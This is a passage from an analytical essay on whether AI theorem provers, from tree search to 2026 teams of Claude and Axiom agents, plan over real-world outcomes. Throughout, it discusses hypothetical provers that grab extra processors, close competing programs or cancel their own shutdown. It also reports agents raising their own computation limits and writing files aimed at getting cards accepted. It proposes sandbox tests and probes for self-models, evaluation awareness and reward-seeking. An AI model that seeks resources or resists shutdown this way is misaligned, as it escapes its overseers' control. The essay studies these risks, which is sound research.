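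An agent that follows the theory keeps doing the computation with the highest value until none has positive value, and then acts. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) tested a version of this on the board game Othello against a standard search that looked six moves ahead. Russell's program won six of eight games while examining about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for its opponent.

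*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) separates choosing what to compute from choosing an action to carry out in the real world. Chess and Othello programs eventually have to choose such an action, which is their next move. A prover has no move to make, so the benefit of its computations is a better chance of having a proof to deliver.

### Which branch to try first

Suppose a prover can explore two branches. Branch A has a 40% chance of closing, meaning that it produces a complete proof, and takes 10 seconds. Branch B has a 60% chance and takes 30 seconds. Suppose also that the chances are independent and that each branch uses all its time whether or not it closes. One simple rule ranks them by chance of success per second:

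- A: 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.04 per second
- B: 0.60 ÷ 30 = 0.02 per second

Under this rule, the prover tries A first, although B is more likely to work. If A fails, which happens 60% of the time, it then tries B, so the search takes 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28 seconds on average. Starting with B would take 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 seconds. The chance of finding a proof is 76% in either order.

This ratio comes from a model of search by Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane, not from Russell and Wefald's formula. Simon and Kadane imagined digging for treasure at several sites. In *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, Geiger and Barnett extend the model to searches that can rule out a whole site. One of their examples is a theorem prover looking for any acceptable proof. They prove that if two neighbouring steps can be swapped, doing the one with the higher ratio first lowers the expected cost.

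Russell and Wefald's formula subtracts a penalty for time instead of dividing by time, so someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose a proof is worth 100 points, stopping without one is worth nothing, and each second deducts half a point. Branch A is then worth 40 − 5 = 35 points, and B is worth 60 − 15 = 45. These scores assume that the prover will stop after one branch, a "single-step assumption" that Russell and Wefald found untenable in general. If the prover can try both branches, it should start with A, which is worth 76 − 14 = 62 points, compared with 76 − 17 = 59 for starting with B.

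The ratio rule can also go wrong if the search looks only one step ahead. In an example from Geiger and Barnett, with their units of cost read as seconds, a step takes 5 seconds and has a 20% chance of finding a solution, or 0.04 per second. It also has a 50% chance of making a second step available, which takes 1 second and has a 70% chance of finding a solution. Together the two steps have a 55% chance of success and take 5.5 seconds on average, or 0.10 per second. A search that ignored the second step would postpone the first, even though it is a very good option.

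Proofs form AND/OR trees, and Geiger and Barnett show that the best order for searching such trees can't always be fixed in advance, because it depends on what the search finds along the way. To use its time well, a prover may therefore have to keep estimating how likely each option is to succeed and how long it will take. This looks much more like planning than working down a fixed list does.

### A plan or a time-saving rule?

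Suppose a prover ranks its branches by these ratios. It predicts how long a physical machine will take on each branch, and it prefers the one likely to produce a proof sooner. By Arbital's definition, it could be called a consequentialist with one very narrow real-world concern.

Such predictions can also be wrong in a way that Lean's result for a tactic can't. In *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction*, Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda (2024) built schedules for Vampire, an established prover that does best when it tries many strategies for short periods. From their measurements, they expected one schedule to solve 6,789 problems, but it solved 6,612 when they ran it. Most of the problems it unexpectedly failed to solve had been predicted to finish exactly as a strategy's time ran out, and they usually took longer when measured again. The logic hadn't changed,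 but the amount of computation the same search needed varied slightly from run to run.

The same experiment also supports the opposite view. Bártek and colleagues built their timetables with a rule much like the ratio above, which repeatedly adds whichever strategy would solve the most new problems per unit of extra time. The rule produced a timetable for a two-minute run in less than a minute, and that timetable solved over 99% as many problems as the best possible one, which took more than 16 hours to compute. But Vampire only follows the finished timetable while it looks for a proof, and doesn't apply the rule. Its search uses time efficiently because of choices that people and a scheduling program made beforehand, so the prover needs no preference about time.

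Even when a search weighs time as it runs, the theory usually leaves it little to plan about. *Learning to select computations* (2017) assumes that computations "have no external effects" and only incur a penalty. Hay and colleagues set a fixed penalty for each computation. The search can respond by choosing different computations or stopping, but it can't lower the penalty per computation.

A fixed penalty per computation also limits how much computing is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty. If perfect information is worth at most 100 points and each computation subtracts 1 point, the average can't exceed 100, though a single run may be longer. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 points would raise the limit to 10,000. A system that could influence the penalty would therefore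 have a reason to lower it, and the theory doesn't cover that possibility.

More computing power is the clearest case. With a second computer, the prover in the example could explore A and B at the same time. It would finish after 10 seconds if A closed and after 30 if it didn't, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 seconds instead of 28. Even if renting the computer first took two seconds, the prover would save four seconds on average. A rule that ranks branches can't select this option, because renting a computer isn't a branch.

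A system that planned to have the proof early could discover useful actions outside the proof space. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report on AI that speeds up science, calls a goal consequentialist if, once you know the future state, learning which actions led to it gives you no more information about whether the goal was achieved. Having a proof by noon is such a goal, because it is achieved whether the prover orders its branches well, rents a computer, or shuts down somebody else's program.

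One sign of planning over outcomes is that a system considers several different ways to save time, including some that nobody listed for it. The unlisted ones matter because a programmer could add "request another processor" to a prover's list of actions, with an estimate of the seconds it would save, and an extended ranking rule might then choose it often. That choice would have a physical effect that the search took into account, but the search would still be choosing from a closed list and couldn't go on to steal a processor.

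An engineer could also run a similar test by slowing the machine down instead of filling its disk. If a second program halved the prover's speed, the ratios for A and B would fall to 0.02 and 0.01, and the rule would still try A first. A system that planned to get the proof early might close the second program or ask the engineer for more time.

Such tests are informative only if the system can act on the preference they test for. A prover limited to tactics can't rent a computer, so its failure to rent one is no evidence about how it would behave with a command line. To find out, researchers would have to give it a command line in a sandbox, let it discover that extra processors were available, and check whether it used them because they would help it finish the proof sooner.

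## Checking for models of other agents and of the system itself

A system that plans to deceive somebody has to predict what that person will conclude, because a lie works only if the listener believes it. Persuading people and getting around their attempts to intervene require similar predictions. To plan to resist shutdown, a system also needs a model of itself as a process that somebody can stop, and it has to predict that being stopped would make its preferred outcome less likely.

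*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the cleanup. An AI that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, and planning to do so would require some model of them.

### An opponent who exists only on the board

Chess is a good test case because playing well involves predicting another agent. Suppose a program can either make a safe move that wins a pawn or set a trap. The trap wins a queen, worth about nine pawns, if the opponent misses it, but loses a pawn if the opponent spots it. A program that always assumes the best reply expects to lose a pawn by setting the trap, so it makes the safe move. Another program uses the opponent's past games to estimate a 30% chance that the opponent will miss the trap. It values the trap at 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1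 = 2 pawns, so it sets the trap.

The second program has a model of a particular person and uses it to exploit their mistakes. The model covers only which moves the person tends to make in which positions, so the resemblance to the behaviour in the risk arguments is limited. It doesn't include the person's finances or their ability to unplug the computer, and the program can't consider offering a bribe, even if that might work better than setting a trap.

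The program's model of itself is just as narrow. To look several moves ahead, it has to predict its own later moves, but it models itself only as the player of the white pieces. The positions it searches would be the same even if somebody were about to unplug the computer. A system can therefore plan far ahead against an opponent it models, and even trick that opponent, without planning over anything outside the board.

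### Proofs as winning strategies

Proof search may seem to lack even this much of an opponent. But logicians have found ways to treat a proof as a strategy for winning a game against a challenger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) describes a version by Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz, in which a Proponent states a theorem and an Opponent challenges it. In simplified form, the rules needed for a small example are:

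- A player challenges "A and B" by asking for one half, and the other player answers by stating that half.
- A player challenges "if A, then B" by stating A, and the other player answers by stating B.
- The Proponent can state a basic claim, such as p, only if the Opponent has already stated it.
- Each player can challenge a given statement only once, and a player with no legal move loses.

The theorem from the earlier Lean proof, that if p and q, then q and p, gives this game:

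| Move | Player | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent | states "if p and q, then q and p" |
| 2 | Opponent | challenges it by stating "p and q" |
| 3 | Proponent | answers with "q and p" |
| 4 | Opponent | asks for the left half, q |
| 5 | Proponent | can't state q yet, so asks for the right half of "p and q" |
| 6 | Opponent | states q |
| 7 | Proponent | states q and wins |

At move 4, the Opponent could have asked for p instead. The Proponent would then have asked for the left half of "p and q" and won in the same way. A winning strategy has to cover both requests, since it is a "complete conditional plan of action" that wins whatever the Opponent does.

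The Opponent's choice at move 4 corresponds to the constructor tactic in the Lean proof, which left q and p to be proved separately. In an AND/OR tree, the Opponent chooses at the AND nodes and the Proponent at the OR nodes. Walter Felscher showed in 1985 that a statement has a proof in intuitionistic logic, where "p or not p" isn't automatically a theorem, exactly when the Proponent has a winning strategy.

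Jaakko Hintikka's games concern truth instead of proof. For the claim that there is always a larger prime, the challenger names a number and the defender must answer with a larger prime. The usual proof, given earlier, also provides the defender with a winning strategy. If the challenger names 4, the defender computes 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25 and answers 5, the only prime that divides 25.

### Why the challenger is not an agent

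A prover may not be planning against another mind, even if a proof can be described as a strategy for beating an opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* asks what the players in such games are trying to achieve, and often finds no good answer. Hintikka cast the challenger as a hostile Nature, but the entry considers Nature's motivation irrelevant. Lorenzen described some moves as "attacks", although they can look more like help. The entry compares them to an examiner who picks one half of an "A and B" statement and invites a student to prove it.

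The Proponent's strategy works equally well whether the Opponent is hostile, helpful or choosing at random, and whatever the Opponent believes. Both players can see every statement, so the Opponent has no hidden moves. A prover would therefore gain nothing by predicting the Opponent's challenges, since the proof has to cover every possible one.

Hidden moves change this. In another game from the entry, one player secretly picks 0 or 1, and the other wins by picking the same number. Neither player has a strategy that always wins. But if you knew that your opponent picked 1 in 70% of games, you could win 70% of the time by always picking 1, so studying the opponent would help.

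Predicting the opponent helps in chess, even though no moves are hidden, because nobody can search the whole game. A prover can't search everything either, so it may benefit from predicting which statements will be hard to prove. But those predictions are about the statements, not a person who might challenge them.

Even handling lies doesn't require a theory of when or why people lie. In Ulam's game, one player thinks of a number and the other asks yes-or-no questions to find it, but the first player may lie up to a fixed number of times. If only one lie is allowed, the questioner can ask every question three times and take the majority answer, which is always true.

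### Agentic planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophic risk is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. It also requires them to have two other properties:

- Agentic planning: the system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

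The "world" in the first definition can be very small. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaGo as agentic planners, even though they plan only over games. But he says AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. As a rough test, he asks whether a system's models would let it answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system also has to use those models when it makes plans.

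A chess program that searches ahead is an agentic planner without strategic awareness, and a tree-search prover probably is too. Carlsmith doesn't discuss provers, but his definition doesn't require a system to have any particular opportunities to act in the world or to make plans about its surroundings. A prover that compares tactics by the proof states they lead to therefore seems to qualify as an agentic planner, even if it isn't an "agentic prover", a term that refers to its tools. However, its proof states contain nothing about computers or people unless somebody puts them into the axioms, so it can't represent what more computing power would do for it.

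A system can model real people and still fall short of strategic awareness. A self-driving car, for example, may predict that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. As Carlsmith understands these systems, they combine route planning with short-term predictions about traffic, which is too narrow a basis for answering his questions.

Provers that use language models are harder to classify. A general language model may be able to explain in detail what happens when somebody shuts down a server, but this is evidence of what information the prover has, not of how it picks tactics. Carlsmith similarly excludes a system that writes an excellent business plan on request if it doesn't choose its output to promote its own objectives.

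*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) links strategic awareness to situational awareness, which it describes as a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. A system can have one without the other. For example, a prover could learn from a label in its input that it is in training, without having any model of what it could do with power.

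### Signs that could mislead

A language-model prover might write "we may assume that n is even" or "the reader can check this". These phrases are weak evidence that it represents itself or a reader, because mathematicians routinely write them and the model could be copying their style.

A theorem's subject also doesn't by itself show whether the prover models other agents or itself. A theorem in game theory might mention two players and their beliefs, but the prover could handle these as ordinary mathematical objects. It could even prove a theorem about itself without having a self-model. Suppose engineers write out the prover's own code in Lean and ask it to prove that the program never gets stuck in a loop. The proof states would describe the program doing the search, but the search could go exactly the same way if the code belonged to a different program. To have a self-model, the system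 would have to connect that description with the process now running.

Researchers can also use a probe, a simple program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's activations, and took the results as evidence that the chat model had a model of its user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well a program could predict such attributes from the wording of the conversations alone. For gender, the program was 92% accurate, compared with 94% for the best published probe. For age, both reached 98%, and for education the program did slightly better. The conversations came from language models playing users with those attributes, so the text contained many clues. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model.

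The same check provides good evidence for a different claim, that a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board. Placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly give that state. A program that tracked where players had put discs but ignored the flips was right on about 81% of squares, while a probe of the network was right on about 98%. A claim about a prover would need a similar comparison, because a probe that seems to detect that the user is a student might only be detecting that the theorem is easy.

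Probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested have a related problem, because they can respond to a prompt's format rather than its purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, for example in multiple-choice form, and a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. After training on examples whose format did not reveal their purpose, the probe made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. Lean theorems have a rigid format whether they come from a benchmark or from a mathematician who needs the result, so a standard probe might label nearly all of a prover's work as a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that such scores also depend on how researchers word the prompts used to build the probe.

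A model's account of its own reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its models reasoned more about how they were being graded as training went on, and warned that such reasoning might continue without appearing in their text.

### Changing what the system believes

Interventions give better evidence. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed a language model's beliefs about its user into 128 numbers, changed them, and wrote them back into the network. Changing the model's belief about the user's intentions changed whether it refused the same harmful request. In one model, the method changed the targeted belief in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. It also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so it wasn't very precise.

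Researchers could change a prover's internal representation of the user from "expert" to "beginner" while keeping the theorem fixed. If the prover then chose different tactics, its user model would be affecting the proof. That wouldn't show that the prover was planning for the user's reaction, because it might have learned that proofs in beginners' textbooks use simple tactics and be following that pattern.

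*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards one way of writing code while another authority, such as the user, wants a second way. The other set reverses their preferences. The researchers measured how much more often the model wrote code in a given style when it believed the grader preferred that style. The reversal matters because documents about a style might make a model use it more often for other reasons, such as thinking the user would like it too.

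For a prover, the two styles could be short proofs and proofs with detailed comments. As an invented example, suppose one copy believes that the grader wants short proofs and the user wants comments, and it writes short proofs 80% of the time. The copy with the opposite beliefs does so 30% of the time. The gap of 50 percentage points would be evidence that the prover was following the grader. In the actual experiment, the gap tended to grow during training in versions of OpenAI's o3 model.

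The kernel ignores comments, so training only on its verdicts would have done little to teach a prover which comments a grader prefers. A large gap would not mean that an invalid proof had come from reasoning about the grader either, since a model can also cheat out of habit. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped.

A similar comparison could test for a self-model. Researchers could give two copies of an agentic prover the same long proof in a sandbox. They would tell one that its own computer will shut down at noon, and the other that a different computer will. If only the first copy saves its unfinished work before noon, it has probably connected the warning with its own situation. A fixed reaction to the word "shutdown" wouldn't explain the difference, because both copies received a shutdown warning.

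Saving the work is harmless, and most people would want a prover to do it. Cancelling the shutdown would be more worrying. If the prover did that, the researchers could repeat the test and promise that another computer will continue from the saved file. If the prover believed the promise and had cancelled the shutdown only to get the proof finished, it would have little reason to cancel it again.

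## Judging actual provers, from tree search to teams of agents

The questions about a prover's model, goal, actions and view of other agents are easiest to answer for AlphaProof, a tree-search prover for Lean that Google DeepMind announced in July 2024. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes its design. The large projects of 2026 also used Lean and the same kind of checker, but the systems around the checker were very different.

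### AlphaProof

AlphaProof searches Lean proof states by applying tactics that a neural network generates as text. The network also estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's uses both outputs to select which branch to explore next.

AlphaProof's reward is −1 for every tactic, so a proof with twelve tactics in a row scores −12, and training favours short proofs. AlphaProof searches an AND/OR tree, and when a tactic splits a statement into parts, the split gets the score of its hardest part. For example, if the constructor tactic leaves p, which takes two more tactics, and q, which takes five, the score from there is −5 rather than the sum, −7.

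HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 forerunner from researchers at Meta, also borrowed from AlphaZero, but it scored a split by multiplying the estimated chances of proving each part, so parts with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 gave 0.45. It proved 65.4% of a held-out set of theorems in the Metamath proof system, and 82.6% after also training on its own attempts at those theorems.

Both scores measure only proofs. AlphaProof's reward doesn't include running time, since a tactic gets a reward of −1 whether it takes a millisecond or a minute.

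People had written far too few formal problems to train a system like AlphaProof. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a translator based on Google's Gemini model turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Many were bad translations, but AlphaProof could try to disprove a statement as well as prove it, so even a false one could be useful for training.

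On hard problems, AlphaProof also trained while it was working on them. A language model wrote many variants of the problem, and the prover trained on those. If the problem were to prove an inequality for every n, the variants might include the case n = 2, a weaker inequality and a more general one. A trick that the network learned on the case n = 2 might then work on the original problem.

As with Vampire's timetables, the system benefits from a plan that it didn't make. Engineers decided beforehand that it would work on an easy problem to get better at a hard one. This looks like means-end reasoning, but the search didn't compare practising with trying the target again.

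Google DeepMind (2024) ran AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Together they solved four of the six, a silver-medal standard. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

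Those scores are now out of date. In December 2025, a prover from the company Axiom Math solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, before the contest ended. It solved the other 4 in the following days. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 110 minutes and 561 tactics for one of the proofs. Within a year, agentic provers were completing proofs millions of lines long.

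AlphaProof is still the best example of planning within a closed domain. It looks ahead through proof states, compares them and picks tactics accordingly, but it receives no input about events outside the proof, such as a power cut or a user becoming impatient. In Carlsmith's terms, it is an agentic planner without strategic awareness. But its network writes tactics as free text, so the action space is closed only if the Lean environment keeps it closed.

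### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of the proof into Lean in 11 days, filling in everything it needed that Lean's library lacked. The result has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

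Anthropic ran the agents on software based on Claude Code, its programming tool, which lets a model edit files and run commands. The agents also used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that researchers at the university's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

The tree is AlphaProof's AND/OR tree on a much larger scale. Each entry, which the agents call a card, holds one statement. An agent can prove card A by assuming cards B and C before anyone has proved them. Once B and C have proofs, the platform marks A as proved too, and the change passes up the tree towards Fermat's theorem at the top.

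The main difference is where the statements to be proved come from. In AlphaProof, Lean computes what remains to be proved after each tactic. The Claude agents wrote their own intermediate statements, and some were false. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one agent accepted a false lemma, arguing that a particular case was fine. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

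The agents divided the work among themselves. People wrote the one-line Lean statement of the theorem, but no other Lean and no mathematics. They occasionally gave instructions about priorities, such as asking for a particular theorem soon. They also made the important decision to move the agents to Prove2Me after early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating well. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that part of the ability to plan an 11-day proof came from the shared tree rather than from any agent.

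### Forecasts about work and about readers

The agents estimated how long tasks would take and used the estimates to choose what to do next. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that another had estimated a few days for a lemma that depended on a result the project had estimated at months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of another major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took over a step estimated at "weeks" and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written earlier already contained the hard part. The agents also finished the result estimated at months within a week.

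The forecasts were often wrong, but they were about events, since how long a team of agents will spend on a lemma doesn't follow from the axioms of mathematics. The agents also acted on such forecasts. On the tenth evening, one switched to an easier version of a difficult statement to avoid having to "sink a night" into the original. AlphaProof's search can also abandon a branch, but not because of a judgment about how best to use the next eight hours.

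The agents also took account of readers. Half an hour after the platform marked the theorem as proved, a staff member asked in the team's chat whether the whole thing was now formalized. An agent reasoned that a careful answer would "prevent over-claiming to colleagues". It explained that the platform checks cards one at a time, and that until a full recheck was complete, people should say only that the theorem was proved on Prove2Me. The agent was planning over a real-world outcome because it chose its words for their effect on what people would believe, even though that belief would be true.

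Claude chose most of the excerpts behind this account, and Anthropic published them. But readers don't have to trust the agents' written reasoning to know that an agent swapped one statement for another and that an agent sent the caveat.

The finished files offer another kind of evidence about the goal. When staff later asked Claude to assess the proof, it reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appeared in over 300 files. These files look like the work of agents trying to get each card accepted, since a team trying to build a useful library for mathematicians would have shared its lemmas. The repetition may be partly due to the platform, which had agents prove every card in isolation, and nobody had asked for a library.

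Lean stops a computation that runs beyond a set limit, and about 11,700 of the files set their own limits, some at up to 2,000 times the default and some with no limit. This is an ordinary option in Lean and broke no rule. But the theory of metareasoning in the section on actions treats the penalty for computation as fixed, and these agents could change one of the limits on their own computation.

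### How people checked the Fermat proof

The agents pointed out a gap in the platform's "proved" mark. Prove2Me compiles each proof against the statements it depends on, so the proof of A could in principle assume B while the proof of B assumed A. Lean would accept both files, but neither statement would have a real proof.

The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, then built them as a single Lean project, which rules out circular support. The build would have failed if the theorem had depended on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Comparator confirmed that the files prove the intended statement, and the independent checker nanoda accepted every declaration.

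None of this checking covered how the agents behaved over the 11 days. Anthropic's account describes no agent acting outside its task, but that comes from reading what the agents wrote and did, not from the kernel.

Work of this kind soon needed less time and money. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported in November that Anthropic's researchers could do the same job in 30 hours. Anthropic's staff also used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. That took three days on Prove2Me.

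### The classification of finite simple groups

Groups describe symmetry, and every finite group breaks down into simple groups much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Its proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines.

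People did more of the planning here than in the Fermat project. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), includes the blueprint that the team gave the agents at the start. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), staff divided the theorem into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Agents handled the work below that level. Lead agents broke up the hard arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean code into a shared repository. An agent that needed a result nobody had proved yet could assign the proof to another agent.

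An agent that delegates needs some model of the rest of its team, but it has to predict only that a job it hands over will get done. The Fermat agents did more than that when they questioned one another's estimates.

The project also ran short of computing power. The agents wrote code faster than Lean could recheck everything that depended on it, so Axiom's engineers had to build a new system for storing and sharing results across machines. The machine in Minsky's story gets itself more computers, but here people noticed the shortage and fixed it. So while the project as a whole certainly included planning about physical resources, the engineers did it.

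People also made the main decision when the published proof turned out to contain an error. The team had based part of the work on John Walter's 1986 paper about the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the agents found a counterexample to one of the paper's claims. A later proof would have required a great many new prerequisites, so the team consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. The mathematicians found another route based on Solomon's work from 1976, and AxiomProver then proved the new theorem it needed.

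The company's system proved a theorem that wasn't in the original plan, but it doesn't seem to have set that goal itself. The agents found the fault and proved the replacement. Choosing which replacement to prove meant weighing how much work each route would cause, and according to 虎嗅网, that choice came out of the conversation with Lyons and Solomon.

Lean's kernel checked every logical step of the finished proof. Outside specialists were also satisfied, including Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains Lean's main library. Human judgement matters because the kernel can't check whether the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list match the ones mathematicians intend.

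### The Riemann hypothesis

The Fermat and classification projects started from proofs that people had already written, but Levent Alpöge and Claude had to find one. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account, which begins with Alpöge combining two ideas that had worked in a much simpler setting and then finding the right place to try them on the real problem.

Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, relies on an object that is zero many times over at the same points. There is no obvious way to repeat a zero like that with ordinary whole numbers, so the new proof imitates the repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expected this one line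 to astonish other mathematicians.

This takes far more creativity than picking a tactic, or than anything AlphaProof did, but it is still a choice between mathematical options for mathematical reasons. Whether the length √X is right doesn't depend on what happens in the world. Originality and difficulty therefore don't bring a prover closer to planning over real-world outcomes, although the far more routine task of deciding whether a lemma is worth a night's work does.

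Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and decided when and in what form to release the proof. He discussed the timing with Anthropic's leadership. According to Torres, he published only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In his account of the mathematics, he doesn't specify which tools Claude had or whether it worked as one agent or many, so readers can use the account to judge who had which idea but not how Claude organised its work.

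The amount of human guidance doesn't simply grow with the difficulty of the problem. Torres cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who compared Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

The checking was unusually open. Sutherland (2026) posted results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes. The current version of con-leche, Breitner's verified checker, took just over three minutes. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof, which Sutherland noted was not a rejection.

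Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so an AI agent helped to test a proof that the same family of models had helped to write. People don't have to take the agent's word for the results, because Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and instructions for repeating the checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported a day later that dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same export.

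### Where the verdict changes

All these systems submit their work to a checker that tests formal objects, and all do some search over proof states. A system starts to plan over real-world outcomes when it chooses its work by predicting things the axioms don't determine, such as how long a colleague will take or what a reader will conclude.

Neither the number of agents nor the length of the run determines whether a prover plans over real-world outcomes. A tree search that ran for a year would still forecast only proof states, and the same is true of a thousand copies of AlphaProof with a fixed program handing out theorems.

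The Fermat agents are the best-documented case of provers planning over real-world outcomes, in the sense that their forecasts and choices concerned files, schedules, one another and their human colleagues. These outcomes were few and closely tied to the job. Anthropic's account doesn't show any agent trying to get more computers for itself or planning around the possibility of somebody stopping the run. A general-purpose model could probably answer Carlsmith's questions about what more power would allow it to do, but the account doesn't show the agents using such knowledge to choose their next card. This evidence isn't enough to call them strategically aware planners.

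The agents differ from AlphaProof in more than scale. Their tools gave them an open action space, so their planning stayed within narrow limits partly because of how they behaved. AlphaProof is limited by its inputs and outputs, and would be even if its network had a different goal.

### Confusing the system with its checker

Lean's kernel checks the proof an agent submits but doesn't limit what the agent does while producing it. Even with a flawless kernel, an agent could spend eleven days doing something nobody wanted and still submit a valid proof. So it is a mistake to argue, as people sometimes do, that an agent is harmless because it only produces Lean proofs and the kernel accepts only valid ones.

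The checker doesn't cover everything the system writes about the mathematics. Torres describes an argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that a successful Lean check may reveal nothing about the written proof it accompanies. In their example, a result OpenAI announced about the equations of fluid flow, they found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An agent's report that it has finished, or that a lemma was easy, is even further from what the checker can test.

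The opposite mistake is to credit proof search with all the abilities of the language model that runs it. Proving theorems doesn't require managing colleagues, though the Fermat agents' messages might suggest it does. AlphaProof solved Olympiad problems without representing any colleagues. If engineers replaced AlphaProof's network with Claude, gave it one proof state at a time and accepted only tactics, Claude would still know what a colleague is but would have none to manage.

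The mistake is possible even within one agent's work. According to Sutherland's log, five computations in the Riemann proof made one checker run out of steps. Each comes from an instruction in the proof for the kernel to settle a claim by calculation. The kernel isn't planning when it follows that instruction, however sophisticated the system that wrote it.

The table's entries are based on the choices each system made and the information it used to make them. For the 2026 projects, the entries describe specific runs, and the same models could get different entries with other tools.

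| System | What its model covers | What its goal refers to | What it can do | Other agents it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search, 2022 | proof states and the chance of proving each | a finished proof | apply tactics | none |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | proof states and the number of tactics still needed | a finished proof with few tactics | apply tactics; fixed routines supply its practice problems | none |
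| Claude agents on Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | mathematics, files, the platform's records, how long work will take | acceptance of every card up to the final theorem, and accurate reports to staff | write and run code, post and review statements, choose tasks, send messages | fellow agents, reviewers and staff |
| Axiom Math's agents on the classification, October 2026 | mathematics, the shared repository, which results are missing | the milestones in a blueprint that people gave them | search for results, write Lean, hand jobs to one another | fellow agents, at least as recipients of jobs |
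| Alpöge with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | mathematics; Alpöge's account leaves the rest open | a proof of a statement that Alpöge chose | suggest ideas and write Lean; Alpöge's account leaves other tools open | Alpöge's account leaves this open |

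## Whether skill at proof search carries over to planning in the world

A prover that predicts only proof states as it works could still have learned most of what planning in the world requires. A system does better at long proofs if it can split a big task into parts, guess which part will be hardest, drop an approach that isn't working and keep track of what remains. Someone moving a hospital into a new building needs the same abilities, but also needs knowledge of lifts, patients and removal vans that proofs don't provide.

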